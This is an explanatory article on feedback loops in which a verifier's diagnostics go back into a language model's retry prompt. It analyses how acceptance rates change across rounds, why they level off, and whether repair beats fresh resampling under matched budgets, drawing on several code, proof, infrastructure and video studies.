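# Feedback loops for language model generation: how verifier feedback in the prompt changes acceptance rates across rounds

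## What happens in a feedback loop, and what does an acceptance rate measure?

A feedback loop for a language model checks each output and, when the check fails, puts the reason for the failure into the next prompt. Programmers use such loops to write and repair code, to produce formal proofs, to make text follow length and vocabulary rules, and to improve prose or images that a second model grades. The generator is the language model that produces the output, and the verifier is whatever accepts or rejects it, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a word counter, or another model. A round is one generation followed by one verdict, and round 0 is the first attempt, before any feedback.

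In these loops, the share of accepted outputs usually rises over the first few rounds. This rise is easy to measure but hard to interpret because each round changes several things at once.

### The loop, step by step

Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, describe the common pattern in software tools as a cycle of generation, validation and repair with a fixed limit. Written out as an algorithm:

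1. Send the task to the generator and collect an output.
2. Run the verifier on the output.
3. If the verifier accepts, stop and return the output.
4. If the verifier rejects and no rounds remain, stop and report a failure.
5. Otherwise build a retry prompt, send it to the generator, and go back to step 2 with the new output.

The retry prompt contains the task, an instruction to try again, the diagnostic (the part of the feedback that describes what went wrong), and usually some of the failed output.

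Suppose the task is to write a Python function `second_largest(nums)` that returns the second-largest value in a list of integers, or `None` if there is none. The verifier runs two tests that the generator does not see: the list `[3, 8, 5]` should give 5, and the list `[4, 9, 9]` should give 4. In round 0 the generator sorts the list and takes the second item from the end. That program passes the first test and fails the second, where it returns 9. The two prompts then look like this:

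| Part of the prompt | Round 0 | Round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Description of `second_largest` | The same description |
| Failed output | None | `return sorted(nums)[-2]` |
| Diagnostic | None | Input `[4, 9, 9]`, expected 4, got 9 |
| Instruction | Write the function | Fix the function |

In round 1 the generator writes `return sorted(set(nums))[-2]`, which drops repeated values before sorting. Both tests pass and the loop stops.

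The same model weights processed a longer prompt in the second round. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, call this post-hoc correction, in which the system revises the output after generation without changing the model's parameters. If the programmer sends the original task in a new session, the bug with repeated values is exactly as likely as before. Any improvement comes only from the text of the retry prompt, so whether feedback works depends on how that text affects the next output.

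### What goes back, who checks, who stops

Builders of these loops disagree about nearly every part of the design, including how much feedback to give the model. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small code models four versions of the retry prompt that differ only in what follows the original task. The first appends nothing, so the model gets the original prompt again, which is called fresh resampling. The second appends the failed program and a notice that it was wrong. This is a form of placebo feedback because the notice carries no information about the particular bug. The third adds the failing input with the expected and observed values, and the fourth also tells the model to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting the program.

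A loop can also withhold the diagnostic and return only the verdict. *SpecLoop* (2026) tested this variant in a system where a model writes a specification for a hardware design and a formal tool checks whether a design rebuilt from that specification is equivalent to the original. When both loops were allowed two retries, the one that returned compiler errors and counterexamples ranked best overall, followed by the one that returned only pass or fail, and then by a single attempt.

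Loops also differ in how much history the prompt includes. Some rebuild the prompt each round from the latest failure, and others keep the whole conversation, including earlier failed attempts. Kiecker and colleagues had to switch one existing tool from rebuilding the prompt to keeping the conversation, and they acknowledge that this slightly changed what the tool does. A failed check doesn't have to lead to a revision. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) lists resampling and backtracking to an earlier step as alternatives.

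Verifiers differ in how much they check and how much they can report:

- Test suites run the program on a sample of inputs. They can report the exact input that failed, and they are silent about every input outside the sample.
- Proof checkers test a formal argument about the program. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) used two such tools, Dafny and Isabelle, among others, and none of its case studies met all the criteria on the first pass; the median was two iterations. In one case study all ten first attempts compiled and all ten failed in both tools, because every one of them used a reserved word as a name.
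- Rules check properties that a short script can compute. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) the verifier for a length constraint counts words, and every verifier in the study returns a success indicator together with a measure of each violation.
- A second model call can grade outputs for which no script exists. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) gives a template in which one call writes and another evaluates, and recommends it where the criteria are clear and feedback demonstrably improves the responses.

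The grader can also be the same model that wrote the output, with a different prompt. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this case from feedback by external tools and from feedback based on the true answers, which nobody has in real use.

The stopping rule can badly distort the results. Most loops stop when the verifier accepts an output or when they reach a limit on rounds. If the decision to stop depends on the true answer, correct outputs never go back for revision, so revision can never spoil them. Kamoi and colleagues criticize an early method called RCI because its evaluation ignored the cases in which the model would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. In current coding agents, the user often sets the stopping condition. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to its agent Claude Code, describes a `/goal`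 command that lets the user define finished work. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, treat stopping as a statistical decision. They use labelled records of past runs to decide how strong the verifier's scores must be before the loop may accept an output, so that the expected share of wrong outputs among the accepted ones stays below a chosen level.

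### The rates

The cumulative acceptance rate at round r is the share of all tasks for which the verifier has accepted an output in round r or earlier. An accepted task stays accepted, so this rate can only rise or stay flat, whatever the feedback contains. A rising curve alone is therefore weak evidence that a method works.

The conditional acceptance rate at round r has a smaller denominator: of the tasks still unsolved when the round starts, it is the share that the verifier accepts in that round. Write A(r) for the cumulative rate and q(r) for the conditional one. A task remains unsolved only if it fails every round, so

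1 − A(r) = (1 − q(0)) × (1 − q(1)) × … × (1 − q(r)).

The two rates can give very different impressions of the same run. The smallest Qwen model that Verma tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6% of 378 short Python tasks in round 0 and 68.8% after up to eight retries with test feedback, a gain of about 12 percentage points. The retries solved 46 of the 164 tasks that round 0 left unsolved, or 28%.

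Published acceptance rates do not always come with a stated denominator. *CollabVR* (2026), a system that pairs a vision-language model with a video generator, reports that its verifier accepted 49.5% of clips at the first attempt and another 14.7% after at most two further attempts, for a final 64.1%. On those figures, about 29% of the clips rejected at first were accepted after retries. But the paper also reports an average of 0.57 retries per step, and if 35.9% of clips failed even after two retries, the average would have to be at least 0.72. Presumably the figures count different sets of steps. A table of how many tasks entered and left each round would have shown whether they do.

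Code researchers more often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent samples passes the tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an unbiased way to estimate it. For each problem they draw n samples (200 in their case), count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n are all failures. Averaging the result over all problems gives the reported score. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred, and it received no feedback of any kind.

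For one of those problems, which asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, a single sample passed with probability 0.17. Five independent samples would include a passing one about 61% of the time, since 1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 0.61. So pass@k is the cumulative acceptance rate of fresh resampling, with the k attempts running from round 0 to round k − 1. The formula does not apply to a feedback loop, because each prompt includes information from the last failure and the attempts are no longer independent. The loop's cumulative rate has to be measured by running it. Verma confusingly calls the loop's curve "pass@1" at k iterations, where k counts the retries.

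All of these rates count acceptances, and an accepted output may still be wrong. Hegazy and colleagues build the distinction into their notation: each round has a verifier's score, which the system sees, and a correctness label, which it does not. That label is the ground truth. A false acceptance is a wrong output that the verifier passes, and a false rejection is a correct output that it turns down. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) writes β for the probability that the verifier accepts a correct output and α for the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the generator is right with probability p, Bayes' rule gives the share of accepted outputs that are correct:

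pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α).

Suppose a hard task has p = 0.3, and the verifier accepts every correct output but has a false-acceptance rate of 10%. It then accepts 37% of attempts, and 19% of the accepted outputs are wrong. This share is higher than the false-acceptance rate because 70% of all attempts are wrong.

### Five ways to raise the number

The function from the worked example failed in round 0 and passed in round 1. At least five things could explain that, alone or together.

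1. Another attempt. Sampling is random. If the generator handles repeated values correctly one time in four, a second try has a fair chance of success with no feedback at all.
2. Information missing from the first prompt. The task description never said whether a repeated value counts twice. The diagnostic settled the point, and a clearer description might have settled it in round 0. Kiecker and colleagues ran one code-generation tool with and without the tests in its first prompt, and the two versions differed mainly in how they started, then converged after the early repairs.
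3. Changed wording. A retry prompt is a different text, and "fix the function" may call up more careful code than "write the function", even if nothing in the prompt describes the bug.
4. Verifier error. The accepted program crashes on `[9, 9]`, where the task asks for `None`, and neither test covers that case. Each extra round gives a wrong output another chance to get through.
5. Real use of the diagnostic. The generator relates the expected 4 and the observed 9 to the line that caused the difference, and changes that line.

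When people say that feedback works, they generally mean the fifth. The second is similar because the content of the diagnostic matters in both cases. But missing information should go in the first prompt, where it requires no extra rounds, while a diagnostic about a particular mistake can only be produced after the model has made that mistake.

### Where the loops came from

Three methods published within weeks of each other in spring 2023 made these loops popular. They already differed in the feedback they returned to the model and the baselines they were compared against.

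In *SELF-REFINE*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write an output, comment on it, and rewrite it, for at most four iterations, with all earlier outputs and comments in the prompt. The main baseline was the same model's output without refinement. With refinement, GPT-4's preference score on dialogue responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its score on mathematics barely changed, from 92.9% to 93.1%. To test whether the gains came from generating extra outputs, Madaan and colleagues had people compare one refined output from ChatGPT with four unrefined ones, and people still preferred the refined output. Kamoi and colleagues later objected that on several tasks the first prompt contained weak or even wrong instructions or examples, which made the initial output easy to improve.

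In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong after each failed trial, and the next prompt included the last few reflections, usually one to three. The paper tested this method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text game, against a baseline that retried after failures without reflections. The baseline stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials, while the version with reflections went on to complete 130 of 134 tasks. The paper's best-known result used a weaker comparison. GPT-4 went from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a benchmark of Python problems, but the 80.1% came from one sample per problem, with no retry.

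Self-Debug was the closest to ordinary programming. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave the model either only a verdict on whether its code was correct, the results of unit tests, or those results together with the model's own line-by-line explanation of the code. They allowed ten turns, but most successful runs ended within three. On translation from C++ to Python, debugging with test results and explanations raised Codex's accuracy from 80.4% to 92.5%. When the model turned questions into database queries, debugging a single first program was as accurate as sampling 16 programs and choosing one by majority vote over their execution results. The baseline used a vote because these tasks came with no tests that could identify a correct query.

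## How do acceptance rates change across rounds, and why do they level off?

Most published curves of cumulative acceptance rise a lot after the first retry, less after the second, and little after the third or fourth. The same curve appears even when the model never changes and gets no feedback, because it solves the easy tasks first and the hard ones remain. People often explain the flattening by feedback losing its effect or the model getting stuck on a bad idea, and sometimes they are right.

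### Seven models on short Python problems

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) reports unusually detailed counts by round. Seven models attempted short Python problems from two standard sets, all 164 in HumanEval and 257 from MBPP. When a program failed its tests, the retry prompt contained the problem, the failed program and Python's error message. Each model had up to four retries per problem. Each cell below gives the cumulative acceptance rate in percent, first for HumanEval and then for MBPP.

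| Model | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 / 55.6 | 73.2 / 66.9 | 75.6 / 69.6 | 76.2 / 70.8 | 76.8 / 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 / 67.7 | 89.6 / 86.4 | 90.9 / 89.5 | 92.7 / 89.9 | 93.3 / 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 / 65.4 | 84.8 / 77.4 | 87.2 / 80.5 | 89.0 / 82.9 | 89.6 / 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 / 72.0 | 91.5 / 85.6 | 92.7 / 88.7 | 93.9 / 91.8 | 93.9 / 92.6 |
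| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 / 70.8 | 90.2 / 81.7 | 92.1 / 85.6 | 92.7 / 87.9 | 92.7 / 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 / 63.8 | 95.7 / 86.8 | 95.7 / 91.8 | 96.3 / 93.4 | 96.3 / 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 / 66.5 | 82.9 / 85.2 | 86.6 / 89.1 | 89.6 / 92.2 | 90.2 / 92.2 |

Every model improved on both sets, and the first two retries produced between 76% and 95% of the total gain. That share slightly overstates the early rounds' contribution, because the total includes only the gains made before Arimbur stopped the loop.

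The gain also depends on how badly the first attempt went. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 17.1 points on HumanEval, more than any other model, but it started low partly because its reasoning text sometimes got mixed into the code. A retry that merely returns the code without that text then counts as a repair.

Arimbur also counted how many HumanEval problems each model first solved in each round. Dividing each count by the number of problems still unsolved gives the conditional acceptance rates:

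| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 54 (19%) | 4 of 44 (9%) | 1 of 40 (3%) | 1 of 39 (3%) | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 of 28 (39%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 1 of 12 (8%) | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15 of 40 (38%) | 4 of 25 (16%) | 3 of 21 (14%) | 1 of 18 (6%) | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 of 21 (33%) | 2 of 14 (14%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 0 of 10 | 10 |
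| Qwen3 32B | 4 of 20 (20%) | 3 of 16 (19%) | 1 of 13 (8%) | 0 of 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 of 22 (68%) | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 (14%) | 0 of 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 of 44 (36%) | 6 of 28 (21%) | 5 of 22 (23%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 16 |
| All seven | 78 of 229 (34%) | 21 of 151 (14%) | 16 of 130 (12%) | 4 of 114 (4%) | 110 |

The rates for individual models vary widely between rounds because they are based on so few problems. Llama 3.3 70B solved 2 of 17 problems in round 2 and 3 of 15 in round 3, but this increase is not good evidence of a recovery, since a single problem moves the round 3 rate by almost seven points. The combined rate in the bottom row is steadier. It falls partly because Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, makes up a growing share of the remaining failures, from 24% at the start of round 1 to 34% at the start of round 4.

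Results also vary between repeat runs. Arimbur set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick its most probable next token, so the same prompt should produce the same program. But in a second run with the same retry prompt, Llama 3.3 70B reached 87.8% after two retries, compared with 90.9% in the first run, a difference of five problems. Arimbur suspects that the hosted model changed between sessions.

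The loop repaired some kinds of error much more often than others. On HumanEval it eventually repaired about 77% of name errors, where a program refers to a variable or function that doesn't exist, and about 66% of syntax errors. It repaired only about 45% of assertion errors, where the program runs but gives a wrong answer, though it repaired about 63% of these on MBPP, which has shorter problems. The message for a name error includes the undefined name, while the message for an assertion error may show little more than that a test failed. Wrong answers were the most common first failure for every model, and they probably make up an even larger share of failures in later rounds because the loop repairs the other kinds more easily.

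Individual problems could change category between rounds. On one, Llama 4 Maverick gave a wrong answer, then used an undefined name, then gave two more wrong answers, and finally wrote a program that never finished. On another, Llama 3.1 8B gave three wrong answers and then solved it in round 3. There were a few problems that none of the seven models solved in any of the five attempts.

### Longer loops, larger tasks, images and video

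Kiecker and colleagues allowed ten retries and tested more kinds of work. They ran four existing repair tools and a plain chat loop on code generation, test generation and translation between programming languages, each with three inexpensive models. One tool ran both with and without tests in its first prompt, making six set-ups. In all six, the completion rate rose steeply and then flattened. Most of the gain came in the first three or four retries, and improvements were close to zero soon after the fifth to seventh.

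Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the tool's design affects the curve's shape more than the choice of model does, because the three models produce similar curves within each tool. That may be true, but nearly every tool in the study ran on its own dataset, so differences between tools could just as well come from differences between tasks. They also didn't repeat every configuration, so small differences between late steps may be noise.

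Their table of gains lists each increase relative to the previous step, which makes late rounds look less productive than they are. If a loop has solved 90% of its tasks and then solves one in five of the rest, its cumulative rate rises from 90% to 92%, a relative increase of only 2.2%. For INTERVENOR, one of the code-generation tools, the first four retries brought average increases of 6.7%, 1.7%, 1.2% and 1.9%, and small gains continued until the tenth. Compounded, these averages imply that roughly a third of the tool's total gain came after the third retry.

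Larger tasks leave more room for improvement. In *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), eight models built websites from deliberately vague requests. An AI agent used each site in a browser to check about 16 features per project, and another model turned the failures into feedback. GPT-5.4's pass rate, weighted by difficulty, rose from 56.6% on the first attempt to 82.1% on the second and 90.1% on the third. The weakest model, Seed-2.0-Pro, went from 26.9% to 44.7% and then 53.7%. Some of this improvement presumably came from feedback that revealed requirements the first prompt left out.

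The acceptance rate depends heavily on what counts as a task. If a project counts as complete only when all its checks pass, GPT-5.4 completed just 52% of projects within three attempts.

Wang and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 eight attempts instead of three, and it reached 100% on both measures. A few of those passes may be false, since human reviewers disagreed with about 3% of the passes they examined. Still, the smaller gain on the third attempt did not mean the model was near its limit.

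Success rates also level off on tasks other than coding. In *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026), agents that use tools to answer questions about images succeeded in about 62% of cases on the first attempt, 70% by the second, 75% by the third and 79% by the fifth.

Retries in the video system *CollabVR* raised the share of accepted clips from about half to almost two thirds. A separate experiment varied the number of attempts per clip from one to five and scored the videos by fixed rules against reference answers instead of using the verifier. The second attempt raised the score by 4.9% and the third by 1.6%. The fourth and fifth each added less than 1%, although they used about as many resources as the earlier ones.

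### Why a curve flattens when nothing changes

Suppose a model gets no feedback and solves task i with the same probability pᵢ at every attempt, whatever happened before. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, so the chance that it has solved the task by then is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The expected cumulative acceptance rate over N tasks is the average of these chances. In the notation used earlier, where k attempts run from round 0 to round k − 1:

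A(k − 1) = (1/N) × Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

Take 100 tasks and a verifier that makes no mistakes. The model solves 50 easy tasks with probability 0.8 per attempt and 30 medium ones with probability 0.3. It can't solve the other 20 at all. On average, this happens:

| Attempt | Easy tasks solved | Medium tasks solved | Cumulative acceptance | Conditional acceptance | Impossible tasks among those attempted |
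|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 9 | 49% | 49% | 20% |
| 2 | 8 | 6.3 | 63.3% | 28% | 39% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 69.3% | 16% | 54% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 72.7% | 11% | 65% |

The model solves most of the easy tasks on the first attempt. By the fourth, almost two thirds of the remaining tasks are impossible, and nearly all the rest are medium. The conditional rate is the average of pᵢ over the tasks still unsolved, so it falls as tasks with high pᵢ drop out, even though each task's pᵢ stays the same from one attempt to the next.

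This is a problem for the most direct account of repair as a fading ability, *The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025). The paper fits an exponential curve, E(t) = E₀e^(−λt), to the effectiveness of successive debugging attempts by 18 models on HumanEval, where E₀ is the share of problems solved at the first attempt and λ is the rate of decay. It reports that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts.

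Fitting the same curve to the conditional rates in the 100-task example gives a λ of about 0.5. Adnan and Kuhn report 0.46 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.53 for a small Mistral model. In the example, the rate has fallen by 67% two attempts after the first and by 77% after three, which is also within their range. So a model with no feedback and no decay in ability could still have an ordinary decay index. Their curves may well be useful for describing how a loop's yield falls, but they can't establish that the model's debugging ability falls with it.

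A curve can flatten without having a ceiling. The example has a ceiling of 80% because 20 tasks are impossible. But suppose the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected share still unsolved after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), so the expected cumulative rate over the first four attempts is 50%, 67%, 75% and 80%. Those four numbers alone might look like a plateau, but the rate passes 90% at the tenth attempt and reaches 99% at the ninety-ninth.

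Real tasks can behave like this. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analyzed repeated independent attempts by Pythia models, a family of small open models, at 128 competition mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance of still having no solution fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over all problems improved much more slowly, following a power law, because a small fraction of the problems were extremely unlikely to be solved on any one attempt. The researchers prove that the exponent of the power law depends on how many problems have success probabilities near zero, so the hardest problems determine the shape of the late part of the curve. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) reaches a similar result by assuming that failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution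 over values between 0 and 1.

A feedback loop doesn't strictly fit the model of fixed probabilities. Each retry prompt contains the last failure, so the chance of success can change from round to round. Arimbur used a temperature of zero, at which resending the original prompt would mostly return the same failed program, so most of the gain from retries in that study must come from the changed prompt. It's still unclear whether the models used the error message or whether any new text would have led them to a different program. Arimbur also drew five independent samples from four of the models at a higher temperature, and the acceptance rates from these samples were within four points of the loop's final rates.

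### Curves that fixed probabilities don't explain

The fixed-probability model does make one prediction that can be tested against a curve, which is that the expected conditional rate can fall or stay level but never rise, because easy tasks leave the pool faster than hard ones. *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the rate rose.

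The 268 tasks are software packages that build correctly on one type of processor and fail on another. In each attempt, a model can inspect and edit the files, then a public build service tries to build the package. The build log goes into the next attempt. Of 163 packages moving from x86 to ARM processors, GPT-5 had repaired 36.8% after one attempt, 48.5% after two and 63.2% after three. The third attempt gained more than the second, even though fewer packages remained. When the 105 packages moving from ARM to x86 are included, GPT-5 repaired 24 of the 196 remaining packages (12%) at the second attempt and 38 of 172 (22%) at the third. A gap this large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times.

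The likely reason is that each attempt starts from the partly repaired package instead of the original. A package with three faults may need three successful edits, and the first two leave the acceptance rate at zero but make the third attempt much more likely to succeed. Jin and colleagues credit the stronger models' reasoning, which probably helps too, but a model that started over each time would have no partial repairs to build on.

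Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite in the same test. It repaired 9.8% of the packages being moved to ARM at the first attempt and none after that. The logs showed that after the first attempt the model usually just rechecked the files it had already edited and made no further changes. The acceptance curve alone could not have distinguished this from the remaining packages being too hard for the model.

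Verifiers with several stages also hide progress. Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, had models write Terraform files, which describe the cloud servers and networks that a program should set up. Each file had to pass a validity check, then a planning check, then a check against the policy for that task. With GPT-4o, 83% of tasks passed within two attempts and 16% used up all four without success. (The reported average of 1.3 attempts per task is too low for those shares, so it probably covers a different set of tasks.)

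Jouini calls this binary convergence, meaning that a task passes almost at once or not at all. But the loop also changed where files failed. Compared with a single attempt, it cut validity failures from 27 to 8 and planning failures from 19 to 7, while policy failures rose from 9 to 14 because files that used to fail earlier checks now reached the policy check, which comes last, and failed there.

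The Terraform study also shows how a task's probability of acceptance can end up near zero. The smaller Qwen model often generated settings that don't exist. The error message identified the setting as unexpected but didn't name the correct one. After all the retries, these mistakes still accounted for 27 of the model's 69 failures. If the model hasn't learned the right name, repeating the same message a fifth or sixth time is unlikely to help.

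There is also evidence that a loop can lower the chance of success. After the third attempt, the vision agents described above mostly reused their earlier sequences of tool calls with small changes. This looks like anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed output tends to reproduce it.

Adnan and Kuhn's restart experiment is better evidence than their decay curves that the chance of solving a task depends on what is already in the conversation. They kept the total at six attempts but cleared the conversation partway through, so the model started again from the original problem. If each task had a fixed chance of success, this should make no difference. They tested nine models with two restart points each, and the final rate rose in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B went from 72.6% to 82.3%. These are single runs on 164 problems, and several models gained only a problem or two,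 but the direction of the results is hard to attribute to chance.

Acceptance rates can level off for at least three reasons: easy tasks leave the pool, the diagnostic lacks information the model needs, and the prompt fills with failed attempts. Which of these are responsible can't be determined from the curve alone. It requires comparing the results with another kind of retry on the same tasks, or examining the outputs.

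### Choosing a round limit

The conditional rate can help decide when to stop retrying, even if the cause of the leveling off is unknown. Its inverse is the average number of retries needed for each new acceptance. Across Arimbur's seven models on HumanEval, this was about 3 retries in round 1, 7 in round 2, 8 in round 3 and 28 in round 4. The first retry was good value, but whether the fourth was worth 28 generations per acceptance depends on the value of a solved problem and on what else the money could buy, such as a fresh start, a stronger model or an hour of a programmer's time.

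Arimbur recommends two retries where cost matters, and *CollabVR* uses two by default. Kiecker and colleagues found most of the gain within three or four retries, but they mainly ask researchers to report and justify their limits. None of these limits can be safely copied to a different kind of task. A limit of one retry would have suited GPT-4o on Terraform, where the last two attempts added between one and two points. With the same limit in the build benchmark, GPT-5 would have missed 24 of its 103 successful repairs on packages being ported to ARM. A better way to choose a limit is to run a short trial with a generous one and record how many tasks enter and leave each round.

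A single retry limit doesn't suit every task. Another retry is probably worthwhile after a name error. If an answer is still wrong after two retries, starting over may work better, and Arimbur suggests sampling new solutions in these cases. If the diagnostic stays the same across rounds, adding the missing information will probably help more than further retries.

Late rounds have another problem when the verifier makes mistakes. If the verifier in the 100-task example accepts every correct output but also 10% of the wrong ones, 9% of the outputs accepted at the first attempt are wrong. Among the outputs newly accepted at the second attempt, the share is 20%, at the third 34%, and at the fourth 44%. The share rises even though the verifier is no less accurate, because the remaining tasks are mostly ones the model can't solve. Real false-acceptance rates can be higher than 10%. In a balanced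 sample of clips from *CollabVR*, the system's best verifier accepted 43 of the 125 clips that human experts rejected.

Extra rounds can lower accuracy if the system keeps revising answers regardless of whether they were already right. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) includes a stress test in which a small Qwen model answers grade-school mathematics problems. The model got 70.0% right without repair and 11.6% right after a fixed five rounds of repair. With a stopping rule that estimates whether another repair will help, it averaged 0.72 rounds and got 72.2% right, which is not clearly better than leaving the answers alone. Under the same rule, a larger Qwen model made no repairs, and its accuracy stayed at 87.5%.

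## Does returning feedback beat asking again from scratch?

Returning feedback sometimes beats asking again from scratch, but by less than the usual before-and-after figures suggest, and in several careful comparisons it loses. Because extra attempts raise the acceptance rate on their own, the fair baseline is fresh resampling with the same verifier and the same budget. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) ask whether using the same computing budget to draw more programs and test each one would have given a better chance of success.

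The two methods should also use the same nonzero sampling temperature, and either both or neither should stop at the first accepted output. The hardest part of matching them is deciding what "the same budget" means.

### Three ways to count a budget

Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds 20% of the time on every task in a set, and a retry with feedback succeeds 30% of the time. One fresh attempt followed by up to four retries with feedback then solves 1 − 0.8 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 81% of the tasks. Five fresh attempts solve 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

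Retries with feedback use more tokens than fresh attempts. The task description takes 200 tokens and a program takes 300. In each retry the model also explains the bug, so its reply takes 450 tokens, and each diagnostic takes 150. The loop keeps the whole history in the prompt, so its five prompts are 200, 650, 1,250, 1,850 and 2,450 tokens long. Over a run that uses all five attempts, the model reads 6,400 tokens and generates 2,100. For a single fresh attempt, it reads 200 and generates 300.

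| Budget | Used by the loop | Fresh attempts for the same budget | Solved by fresh resampling | Solved by the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 5 | 5 | 67% | 81% |
| Generated tokens | 2,100 | 7 | 79% | 81% |
| Total tokens | 8,500 | 17 | 98% | 81% |

The loop easily beats fresh attempts when both get the same number of attempts, barely beats them at equal generated tokens, and does much worse at equal total tokens. Showing only the latest failure instead of the whole history would help, but the loop would still use as many total tokens as ten fresh attempts, which solve 89%. A budget in money usually falls between the last two rows, because input tokens tend to be cheaper than output tokens. If input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens, the loop with full history costs as much as nine fresh attempts, which solve 87%.

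The example favors resampling in one respect, since every task has a decent chance of success at each attempt. In a real set, some tasks have almost no chance of success, and seventeen fresh attempts would solve few more of them than five would. The feedback loop can still solve these tasks if the diagnostic supplies information the model lacks.

The gap in prompt length can be much larger in practice. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, had models write proofs for the proof checker Lean. One model's retry prompts averaged about 9,100 tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. Its feedback loop matched resampling at 20,000 generated tokens but was 26 points behind at 200,000 total tokens.

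### Repairing code

Olausson and colleagues tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 tasks from APPS, a harder set that includes competition problems. Each model wrote several initial programs for each task. When a program failed, the model received it with the error message, explained the fault and wrote one or more repairs. Every program counted toward the budget, so ten initial programs with one repair each were compared with 20 fresh samples.

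With GPT-4 on APPS, that run's pass rate was 1.05 times the baseline's. Two initial programs with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh samples. The largest relative gains were about 8% for GPT-4 on APPS and 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval, while GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing on APPS. For a fixed number of repairs per program, starting with more programs consistently raised the pass rate relative to the baseline. Making more repairs of the same programs generally wasn't worth the extra samples.

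Counting programs leaves out the generated feedback, so Olausson and colleagues repeated the analysis counting all generated tokens. The overall pattern was the same, although repair looked somewhat weaker when the system worked on one program at a time. Neither analysis counts prompt tokens, which are the loop's largest overhead.

Olausson and colleagues suspected that poor explanations were limiting repair. When GPT-4 wrote the explanations for a weaker model, the weaker model's repairs beat resampling at every budget. This comparison favors repair, because a GPT-4 explanation costs more than one from the weaker model, and GPT-4 could have written the program itself.

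In the same study, 16 people, nearly all graduate students, explained the bugs in 40 failed GPT-4 programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6% of the time with the human explanations and 33.3% with its own. Of 80 GPT-4 explanations, 32 were obviously wrong, compared with 7 of 80 human ones. Better feedback might therefore allow a loop to outperform resampling when it otherwise would not.

Arimbur's five independent samples per problem allow a similar comparison for newer models on HumanEval:

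| Model | Repair: solved | Repair: tokens | Resampling: solved | Resampling: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

Arimbur concludes that repair becomes more competitive as models improve and that it always uses fewer tokens. The first conclusion may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. Repair ran at temperature 0 and resampling at 0.8, so the comparison changes two things at once, as Arimbur acknowledges. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, but it may also make each one a little less likely to be correct. Llama 3.3 70B's lead is four problems, less than the gap between its two runs with the same prompt.

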